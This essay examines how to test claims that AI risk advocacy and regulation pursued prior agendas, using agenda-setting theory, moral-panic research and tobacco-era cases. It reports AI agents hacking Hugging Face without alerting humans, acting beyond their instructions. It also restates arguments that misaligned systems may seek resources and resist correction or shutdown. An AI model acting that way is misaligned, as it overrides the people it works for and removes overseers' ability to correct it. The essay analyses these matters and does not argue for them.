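# Whether AI Risk Advocacy and Regulation Followed a Prior Agenda: How to Judge the Evidence

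## What it means to say that AI policy followed a prior agenda

The prior-agenda claim is that people who warn of catastrophic harm from AI, and the lawmakers who act on their warnings, are pursuing policies they wanted before there was any danger to point to. Critics on the political right and left both make this claim, usually about different people. It concerns AI risk advocacy, meaning organised efforts to persuade the public or governments that advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm and that governments should act accordingly. Whether the claim holds in a given case depends on dates, authors, money and motives. It also depends on how a problem comes to a government's attention and where the proposed remedies come from, which political scientists have studied for half a century.

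The dispute reached its current intensity in September 2026. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public-radio guide to the factions, gives the background. Over the summer, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without alerting any human. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and other chief executives joined him.

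The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement includes donors who fund much of the work on AI risk. Other critics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to advertise their products, distract from nearer harms, or win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes these theories and rejects them. Others hold that lawmakers are responding to real events. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, introduced a bill after the Hugging Face attack and said the danger "is no longer theoretical".

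Some critics treat the first two charges as one. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan commentary, accuses safety advocates of a "hyper political project" and also accuses Amodei of seeking an AI cartel. The two charges need separate evidence, because a movement that wants to restrain AI companies would seem to want different laws from a company that wants to shut out its competitors.

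### The groups

AI safety organisations research catastrophic risks or campaign about them. A long-established one is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Prominent individual advocates include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Much of the money comes from effective altruist (EA) donors, notably through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. KBIA distinguishes effective altruists, who fund the work, from "safetyists", who do it. The distinction is rough, since the guide lists Yudkowsky, who runs no fund, among the effective altruists.

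The frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of their people have ties to the safety movement. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. But the industry has no common position on regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" the most advanced development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argue against a broad slowdown.

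Critics focused on AI's present harms, often under the name AI ethics, point to biased systems, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of corporate power. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, is the best known of them. Some of these critics regard talk of extinction as a distraction, so they distrust safety advocates as well as the companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from MIRI with one from these critics and one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster. It argues that all three traditions narrow the range of policies people consider, because MIRI's side pushes for centralised control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms treat reform as futile. The comparison uses only one text per group, so it is better evidence about those texts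 than about the wider movements.

Opponents of regulation include Andreessen, his fellow investor Ben Horowitz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political committee that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation. The right is divided on regulation. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, has joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in asking for significant restrictions.

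Both sides pay for publicity. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI on behalf of Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister organisation. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports pay of $2,000 a week at Irreplaceable, a protest campaign with links to an EA-funded safety group. These payments show that the campaigns are organised, but all the parties are organised, so the payments by themselves are not evidence of whether a warning is sincere or invented.

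### Agendas and frames

In ordinary speech, an "agenda" often means a hidden purpose. Political scientists use the word more neutrally, for the set of subjects that people are paying attention to at a given time. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems and proposals get the attention of the press, the public or lawmakers while others do not. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments face many more problems than their attention and resources can cover, so someone always has to choose among them. Scholars distinguish a media agenda (what the press covers), a public agenda (what citizens consider important) and a policy agenda (what officials are seriously working on).

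*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) is the classic study of the link between the media's agenda and the public's. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's campaign news. The emphasis of the coverage matched the voters' ranking of the main issues almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

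These numbers are less conclusive than they look because the tables name only five issues, and a high correlation comes easily with so few points. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove influence. They tested one rival explanation, that voters notice mainly the news about their own candidate, and found that voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole in 18 of 24 comparisons. They dismissed another, that press and voters had both responded to the same events, arguing that hardly anyone could observe a national campaign except through the media. That reply would be weaker today, when people can read announcements without going through the press. Coxon, for example, announced his resignation in a thread on X that drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable.

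The study also separates people's opinions on an issue from the attention they give it, which people arguing about AI tend to confuse. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who held that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Polling by David Shor, reproduced in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, shows the same difference. After Coxon's resignation, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to them, about level with crime, even after a week in which its importance had risen as much as in the whole previous year. A campaign might change that ranking without changing anyone's view of the danger.

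Research later went beyond which issues are prominent. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a shift towards the attributes of an issue, which brought the field close to the study of framing. A frame simplifies an issue by stressing some elements and leaving others out. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies three frames in American debate about AI from 2017 to 2019. People who framed AI as innovation tended to ask for research money and training, while those who framed it as a matter of ethics were more likely to want strict regulation. The third frame, competition, presented losing a contest with China as the threat. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame gained ground only in later years.

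Choosing a frame is no more dishonest than choosing a subject. The break-in at Hugging Face can be described as a loss of human control over machines or as negligence by one company, and both descriptions may be accurate. The choice affects which remedy seems obvious, so advocates compete over the framing.

### Kingdon's account of how proposals advance

The most influential theory of the policy agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in which he asks why some subjects become prominent in government while others do not. According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, he drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transportation.

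Kingdon argued that three processes run side by side, each at its own pace. He called them streams, and his theory is known as the multiple streams framework.

In the problem stream, officials can attend to only some conditions. They may notice one because statistics show it is getting worse, reports on existing programmes reveal a failure, or a disaster makes it hard to ignore.

In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. Kingdon described a community of researchers, congressional staff and others whose ideas float about in a "policy primeval soup". *Garbage Can*, a page of University of Utah course notes, reproduces the passage. These specialists criticise and amend one another's ideas over long periods and get listeners used to them, which Kingdon called "softening up". Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* says proposals do better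 if they seem technically feasible, affordable, consistent with decision makers' values and attractive to the public.

The politics stream contains elections, the demands of interest groups and the "national mood", by which Kingdon meant officials' sense of what the public wants. An election can change what is possible without altering the problem or the available remedies.

The streams are largely independent, and Kingdon found no guarantee that a workable idea will be ready, or the politics favourable, when a problem becomes urgent. Someone has to join the streams, and he called those who try policy entrepreneurs, meaning people or groups that invest time, money or reputation in promoting a proposal. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (Kingdon's book, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Officials' attention often moves on before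 anyone could develop a feasible solution from scratch, so an advocate who starts drafting after a disaster will probably be too late.

They wait for a policy window, a short period in which a proposal can advance because attention, a ready solution and political willingness coincide. In a recent survey of research on Kingdon's framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis keep his emphasis on how briefly such windows stay open. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, a new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood may open a window, and it closes when the crisis passes, the problem appears to be fixed, a key official leaves or no single alternative emerges. Activists teach each other this kind of preparation in public.

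The weeks after the Hugging Face attack follow the pattern closely. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the safety advocates, reports that Representative Greg Casar had come to take extinction risk seriously through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and that this laid the groundwork for his reaction to the attack. The book's effect on Casar is an example of softening up. Soares had been making the argument for years and used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. He said that when he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, about six came through the room with urgent questions.

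### The garbage can model

Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from the study of organisations. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, drew on research into universities to describe "organized anarchies", whose members have inconsistent goals, only partly understand how their organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. In an organised anarchy, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive more or less independently, and each occasion is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Textbook decision makers, by contrast, notice a problem, list the options and pick the best. In the garbage can model, a solution is somebody's product, and its makers look for a use for it. The paper gives the example of the computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question" and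 not only a tool that payroll managers discovered when they needed one.

They simulated the idea with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period, every decision maker puts energy into the choice nearest to completion among those open to them, and each problem attaches to a choice by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once the energy spent on it covers the energy needed by all the problems attached to it. The decision makers have 110 units of energy over the whole run, which a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 reduces to 66 effective units. The twenty problems need 22 units in total under a light load and all 66 under a heavy load, when any misdirected effort leaves something undone.

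The simulation represents solutions only as a coefficient. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies their verbal theory, which matches particular solutions with particular problems. The simulation therefore does not independently test the idea that later writers borrowed, of solutions in search of problems. That idea rests on their argument and on the university studies. They also claimed only that the model describes part of what most organisations do, part of the time.

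### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term and used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or a policymaker's personal experience. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, prefer the political scientist Thomas Birkland's stricter definition from 1997. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

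The Hugging Face attack meets this definition fairly well. Coxon's resignation fits only Kingdon's looser wording, as a symbol that caught on. People choose when to resign and can arrange publicity beforehand, which nobody can do for a genuine accident, so investigators have more reason to ask whether the resignation was planned than whether the attack was.

Birkland included "potential" in his definition because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also mobilize interest groups, which often try to widen or contain the issue. Changes in law are much less certain. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings, which repeatedly capture attention but seldom produce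 new policy. They also cite research suggesting that single events rarely open a policy window, and that windows tend to open after experience has accumulated.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it was not confined to one place, and it unfolded over months. It still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. Advances in AI capability also arrive gradually, through a build-up of test results and warnings, so someone who dates the start of official concern from one dramatic incident may miss most of its history.

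### What the age of a proposal can show

On all of these accounts, it is normal for a proposal to be older than the event that advances it. For example, according to DeLeo and colleagues, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill overcame a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Legislators had been arguing about oil pollution well before the tanker ran aground, but that does not make the spill any less real.

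If advocates had a draft bill, a list of demands or a funding plan before July 2026, that is very weak evidence about their honesty, because sincere and opportunistic advocates are about equally likely to have prepared them. Someone who had sincerely feared such an incident for years would have had those things ready, and so would someone who wanted control of the industry and was looking for an excuse.

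The same reasoning applies to the other side. Roth (2026), in *Whose AI?*, discusses reports that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media were promoting American opposition to data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. A Gallup poll in March 2026 had found that 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, told the *New York Times* that foreign actors "aren't manufacturing American debates" about AI but exploiting them. Roth worries that officials will use the foreign campaign to dismiss objections that residents hold for their own reasons. Anyone who accepts Brandt's distinction for opponents of data centres has to accept it for safety advocates too, and for companies and investors who wanted lighter regulation long before competition with China gave them an argument for it.

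Kingdon's theory does not rule out bad faith, however. It describes how proposals advance, and a policy entrepreneur who has waited years for an opening may well exaggerate when it comes. The framework is also so loose that almost any new law can be made to fit it afterwards, so a good fit does not prove good faith. Even a poor match between the remedy and the event is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, because the garbage can model predicts poor matches even when people are sincere. Private messages in which advocates admitted that they did not believe their own warnings would be stronger evidence, because the ordinary policy process would not explain them.

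## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

People who accuse AI campaigners of following a prior agenda usually combine the question of whether the campaigners had their proposals and arguments ready before the event they now point to with the question of whether the danger they describe is real. A dated draft can show that a bill was written before an attack, but it isn't evidence about what AI systems can do, and a test of an AI system doesn't show who wrote the bill or when.

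The answers can come in any combination. The long argument over oil pollution before the *Exxon Valdez* spill concerned a real danger. In *Moral Panics*, a sociological study of public scares, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) describe an equally long campaign against a danger they consider exaggerated. In 1940 the newspaper writer Sterling North called on parents and teachers to act against violent comic books. Fourteen years later the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that comics caused juvenile delinquency.

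Warnings that come after the evidence can also be right or wrong. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the medical case against smoking from a paper by two surgeons in 1939, through a confirming study in 1950, to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. In 1976, by contrast, American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated a quarter of the population before abandoning the programme as unnecessary.

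| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or much exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners were ready before the event or finding they cited | Oil pollution: legislators had debated new law for years before the 1989 spill | Horror comics: North demanded action in 1940, before Wertham presented his cases in 1948 |
| The warning came after the event or finding | Smoking: the Surgeon General's report followed published medical studies | Swine flu: officials reacted in 1976 to a pandemic that did not come |

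Sorting a case into a column requires knowing which danger is at issue, and in AI this is often unclear. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) points out that speakers use "AI" for computational methods, particular models, finished applications and speculative future systems, often shifting between them without notice, though a claim that is true of one may be false of another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both believers and sceptics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The paper separates the danger of accidents and misuse, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, from the danger of a system that pursues its own goals against human interests. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence about AI agents that act beyond their instructions,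 but hardly any about biological weapons.

A version of the charge that evidence could decide would therefore name the people, the proposal, the danger and the event, and state whether the people knew the danger was false. The Stanford Review's phrase "premeditated effort" leaves that last point open, since people can also plan ahead for a danger they believe is real.

### Four accounts and what they predict

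People explain AI risk advocacy and the laws it supports in four ways. The invention account is that advocates made up or knowingly exaggerated a danger to obtain policies they already wanted. Critics who use "constructed crisis" as an accusation mean this. The preparation account is that advocates believed in the danger, had proposals ready and used a real event to promote them, as Kingdon would expect of any competent campaigner. The reaction account is that people made their proposals after events and because of them. The company-strategy account, which concerns a different group, is that AI companies promote talk of extreme risk to steer regulation in their favour.

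Luccioni and LaCroix argue for a version of the company-strategy account. They say the main sources of catastrophic warnings are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the frontier companies. In their view, an executive who says a product could destroy civilisation also vouches for its power, and so raises its market value. They add that fear of catastrophe diverts attention from harms AI systems already cause and strengthens the companies' authority over regulation.

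They infer people's intentions from who benefits, but this inference is weak because a company can profit from a warning it believes. Swoboda and colleagues question whether the benefit exists at all. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was spreading, but they found no evidence that the talk caused the investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. They also note that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. One of the team, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. But anyone can look up the dates and funding figures that the argument about ChatGPT depends on.

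More than one account may be true of the same campaign, since its members may have different motives. The company-strategy account can be true even of a sincere executive, who may fear advanced AI and still prefer a licensing rule that smaller rivals cannot afford. Opponents of regulation need the same scrutiny. An investor may knowingly play down a danger, may have opposed all regulation long before AI, or may have turned against a bill only after reading it.

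The accounts lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Evidence | Invention | Preparation | Reaction | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The proposal is older than the event, and perhaps older than any stated worry about the danger | The proposal is older than the event, and so are the warnings | The proposal is later than the event, with no earlier version | Warnings cluster around fundraising, product launches and pending rules |
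| Drafts | Old provisions with a new justification attached | Old provisions, revised in the light of the event | New provisions that answer what went wrong | Wording from companies, and duties that weigh most on their rivals |
| Private documents | Advocates admit that they doubt the danger or are inflating it | Advocates express the same fears in private, and plan for an opening | Surprise, changes of mind and hurried drafting | Staff discuss warnings as a means to sales or favourable rules |
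| Funding | Donors pay for the policy and ignore evidence against the danger | Donors pay for research and proposals for years before the event | Little money before the event, more after it | Companies fund support for rules they like and opposition to rules that bind them |
| People who lose by admitting the danger | They go on denying it, and independent checks bear them out | Some of them concede it, perhaps reluctantly | They concede it after the event | Companies concede vague future dangers and resist costly duties |

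Dates and drafts can quickly refute the reaction account. One draft from before the event with the same provisions is enough to show that the event did not prompt the proposal, though the event may still be why a legislature passed it. An early draft is consistent with both the invention and preparation accounts. Only private documents and the conduct of people with something to lose distinguish those two accounts well.

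The invention account becomes harder to believe when people admit the danger against their own interests. If a firm whose sales depend on public trust concedes that its product is unsafe, advocates who invented the danger would have had to fool people with both the means and the motive to expose them. Luccioni and LaCroix would reply that in AI such a concession is an advertisement. Whether they are right depends on what the company concedes. A company risks very little today by saying that some future system could end civilisation. It invites lawsuits and investigations if it publishes a detailed account of a break-in by its own agents, so that kind of admission is better evidence.

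### Calibration on tobacco, the "white slave" scare and LSD

Tobacco is probably the best-documented case of organised deception about a risk. The tobacco companies hid a danger, whereas, according to the invention account, AI risk advocates made one up. In both cases, the question is how outsiders could establish that people did not believe what they said in public.

Federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled on that question in 2006. According to CNN Money (2006), she dated the conspiracy to 1953, when tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and devised a public relations plan to counter health worries. The next year, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the publicist John W. Hill. Hill advised them to fund science and use it to sow doubt rather than keep away from it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

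The most famous of the industry's internal papers proves less than people suppose. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that contains the line "Doubt is our product". The document also describes a public controversy as a chance "to put across the real facts about smoking and health", which someone who sincerely thought the case against cigarettes was mistaken could have written. A 1972 memorandum by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, also quoted by SourceWatch, describes nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This too is mainly about tactics, which honest campaigners also discuss.

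Internal papers that recorded what the companies believed were more damaging. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* quotes the judge's conclusion that the firms jointly denied a link between smoking and disease "Even Though Their Internal Documents Recognized Its Existence". Kessler also found that they knew nicotine was addictive while publicly denying it. The campaign group is not neutral, but the finding survived an appeal. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* records that in 2009 a higher court upheld the liability of all the defendants except two industry bodies, which the original order had dissolved.

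Medical researchers had no access to the tobacco companies' internal papers, but they established that smoking was dangerous decades before those papers showed that the companies had lied. Similarly, a leaked message might expose a dishonest AI advocate or executive, but finding out what the systems can do would take technical work.

The papers also took more than forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting to come out. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) dates the first leak, of a few thousand documents, to 1994. Millions more followed in 1998 under a settlement between the industry and the attorneys general of 46 states. If nobody has found a confession a few months after an AI campaign, that is only slight evidence that none exists, and it is no evidence of guilt.

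The company-strategy account also has a parallel in tobacco. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and to gain credibility and access. Comparable evidence about AI companies would be a record of staff judging a safety commitment to be ineffective and recommending it for that reason.

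In the "white slave" scare in the United States in the early twentieth century, evidence for the danger itself was lacking. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe newspapers, novels and a film about conspirators who kidnapped young white women and forced them into prostitution. The novelist Reginald Wright Kauffman insisted that he had written only what he had seen and heard. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women to cross state lines for prostitution. Goode and Ben-Yehuda state that nobody found a single case of kidnapping and forced prostitution during the scare. They cite one secondary source for this sweeping claim, so some caution is warranted.

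If they are right, the failure to find victims discredits the story, but it does not show that Kauffman or the newspaper owners invented it. They may have lied to sell copies, or they may have believed rumours that suited the period's hostility to Chinese immigrants. Only evidence of what they privately thought could settle which. Likewise, people who show that a warning about AI was mistaken have not yet shown that anyone made it in bad faith.

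Scientists can also raise a false alarm by mistake. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damages chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, calls the research shoddy and says that a careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Further research settled the question without anyone having to investigate the original researchers' motives. The four-year delay matters for AI policy because governments may act on a test result before anyone has tried to repeat it.

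### Claims-making and moral panics

Sociologists have written extensively about how conditions become public problems, and they use "constructed" in a milder sense than the critics of AI safety do. Spector and Kitsuse (1973), in *Social Problems*, defined a social problem as the process in which members of a group define a "putative condition" as a problem by asserting grievances and making claims. The word "putative" leaves open whether the condition exists. According to Miller's (2018) summary of the approach in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, the condition serves to justify a response that would manage or eliminate it.

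On this definition, smoking, horror comics and AI are all constructed problems, because somebody had to persuade others to treat each as a problem. Real dangers need claims-makers as much as imaginary ones do. A critic who shows that safety advocates chose their examples and rehearsed their message has described claims-making, but has not shown whether the danger was invented. Joel Best, a sociologist who has written widely on such campaigns, notes that researchers seldom treat a problem as constructed independently of earlier claims or claims-makers. A campaign about AI is therefore likely to borrow arguments and advocates from earlier campaigns, whatever its merits.

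The idea of a moral panic also implies that people are more alarmed than they should be. Stanley Cohen set out the idea in 1972, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda later gave it five criteria, which Garland restates in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*. The criteria are that some reported conduct causes concern, that people become hostile to those they hold responsible (Cohen's "folk devils"), that there is broad agreement that the threat is serious, that the reaction is disproportionate to the threat, and that the alarm is volatile, rising suddenly and perhaps fading as fast. Garland thinks this list leaves out the moral character of the reaction, which is essential to Cohen's concept.

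Disproportion is the most important criterion here, because a popular and sudden alarm about a serious threat might be justified. It is also the hardest to establish. Critics of the concept say that nobody can measure concern against harm because the two have no common unit. Goode replies in his 2008 article that the same critics call the fear of LSD a rational response to a real danger, which requires comparing concern with harm. His reply shows that the critics are inconsistent, but it does not provide a common unit.

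In practice, Goode judges whether a reaction is disproportionate by making comparisons and looking for clues. He compares the uproar over "crack babies", whose injuries turned out to be largely a myth, with the indifference to alcohol, which does harm fetuses. His clues include atrocity stories that prove false, rare outcomes that people present as typical, and words such as "plague" and "unprecedented". An example of such rhetoric is the 1966 claim by the head of a New Jersey commission on drugs that LSD was a greater threat than the Vietnam War. Goode adds that a disproportionate reaction does not mean the thing people fear is harmless.

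The clues about language are weak, because people also use the word "epidemic" during epidemics. Comparison is better, but it needs a record of harm, and even where there is one, the count can mislead. Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat the American campaign against sex trafficking in the 2000s as disproportionate, because Congress had put the number of victims at 50,000 a year while well-funded searches found very few. But victims of a hidden crime are hard to find, so the number found is a minimum. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also count the Y2K computer scare as exaggerated, because the faults it caused were minor and scattered. One would see the same result whether the danger had been small or programmers had repaired the important systems in time.

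Both difficulties are worse for catastrophic risks from AI. There are no past extinctions to count, and if governments take precautions and nothing happens, each side will say the outcome proves it right. Anyone who calls the alarm about AI a moral panic must first have estimated the danger some other way, so the label cannot replace that estimate. Luccioni and LaCroix apply the label, but their example of disproportion is a finding that early fears about AI companions were often exaggerated, which has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape control. They recognise that AI departs from Cohen's pattern, because the loudest warnings come from the makers of the product and the villain is an imagined version of their software. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, however, define folk devils as people. By that definition, anger at effective altruists is at least as good a candidate for a moral panic as fear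 of AI, if claims about the movement's power turn out to be inflated.

### Availability cascades and crisis exploitation

Alarm can also spread widely without anyone lying. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, begin with the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. An availability cascade starts when a striking event provides an example and some people express alarm. Others who know little about the subject reasonably take the alarm as information and adopt the belief (an informational cascade). Still others join in to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think (a reputational cascade). Each new expression of alarm makes the example easier to recall, so the belief seems more plausible to the next person.

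Kuran and Sunstein call activists who understand this process and try to set it off "availability entrepreneurs", and find them in government, the media, charities and business. Environmental groups, for example, publicised the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to support tighter regulation, and people acting for corporations publicised unusually large damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Such campaigners may be selfish, altruistic or both, and their campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Kuran and Sunstein chose their main cases to illustrate harmful cascades, so those cases cannot be used to estimate how often cascades are harmful. Their wider list of examples includes McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights.

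The number of people who endorse a warning is therefore poor evidence of its truth. If fifty lawmakers came to fear AI through the same book, their agreement adds little to the book's own arguments. The same is true of fifty investors who assure one another that the danger is science fiction. An investigator should count the people who examined the evidence for themselves and ask what doubters would lose by speaking up. Kuran and Sunstein's proposals include peer review of regulation and a public scientific database on risks, so that people would depend less on each other's impressions.

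Politicians and officials use crises in a similar way. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe the aftermath of a major emergency as a framing contest, in which governments and their critics offer rival interpretations of what happened, who was responsible and what should change. Both sides try to escape blame, gain political strength and advance policies they already support. We could expect safety groups, AI companies and opponents of regulation all to do the same after the Hugging Face attack.

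### When the origin of a claim matters

A safety advocate could object that all this research is irrelevant, because how a belief arose has nothing to do with whether it is true. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, contains several examples. Two speakers held that fiction and culture had conditioned the public to fear AI. One traced talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, and one likened it to a new religion. These speakers might be right about the psychology and wrong about AI, since someone who learned to fear AI from films may still have good reason to fear it.

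The objection succeeds wherever people can check an argument for themselves. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual case for fearing a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with human values. It is hard to specify what people want a system to do. A system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. It may therefore resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. If it is also far more intelligent than they are, they may be unable to regain control. A reader can look for a gap between these steps without knowing who first proposed them or who paid for the research, and any gap would be just as damaging whatever the proposer's motives.

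Whether existing systems do resist correction is harder for outsiders to check, because companies hold much of the evidence, including test results, training records and unreleased models. The public has to rely on the speaker's word, so the speaker's motives become relevant. To judge a statement, readers can ask whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. A company's warning that its new model is dangerous carries weight if the company would have kept quiet about a safe model, but it gives the public no information if the company would have issued it either way. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

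Showing that a group's word is unreliable does not prove the opposite of what it says. Kessler's finding that the tobacco companies had lied about disease gave people reason to disregard their statements, but medical studies showed that smoking kills. Likewise, proof that a safety group had wanted a pause in AI development for ten years would be a reason to look for better evidence than the group's own word, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

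Motives also affect what people leave out. Panzer's memorandum describes raising doubt without outright denial, and a speaker can do much of that with true statements alone, by publishing convenient results and withholding the rest. Readers who check the published claims will not notice the omission, because each one is true. An advocacy group that publicises only alarming tests creates the same problem as a company that releases only reassuring ones. In both cases, the best remedy is to let independent evaluators run their own tests on a model and publish whatever they find. The public then has much less need to know why the model's maker called it dangerous or safe.

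## Dating ideas, proposals and events

Each of the four accounts predicts a different order of events, and dates are usually the easiest evidence to collect, so an investigation should start with them. But an event has several dates, as does a proposal, so someone arguing for one account can pick the pair that gives the order they want.

For an event, the investigator should record when it occurred, when it was discovered, when it was publicly disclosed and when it drew wide attention. For a proposal, the investigator should record when it was first stated in any form, first drafted, published and formally introduced, for example in a legislature. Each entry should name the record that establishes the date. Often a record shows only that a text existed by a certain day, and then the entry should read "no later than" that day.

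These distinctions matter because outsiders can react only to what they have heard of. If campaigners draft a bill after a break-in but before the company discloses it, the break-in cannot have prompted the draft unless someone told them about it. If they draft the bill after the disclosure but before the press reports it, they may simply have reacted quickly. A critic who dates the event from the headlines will wrongly accuse them of having had the bill ready beforehand.

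### The dates of one paper

The dates associated with a single text can be decades apart. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked on German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

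Good's paper was published in 1965 but written earlier. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reproduces Good's note on how the paper came about. He based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes Good writing it in 1965 for *New Scientist*, but it appeared in *Advances in Computers*. The library record at Virginia Tech, where he later taught, gives 5 March 2005 as the date of issue, presumably because the university reissued the paper as a technical report that year. Sorting documents by that field would place the paper forty years too late.

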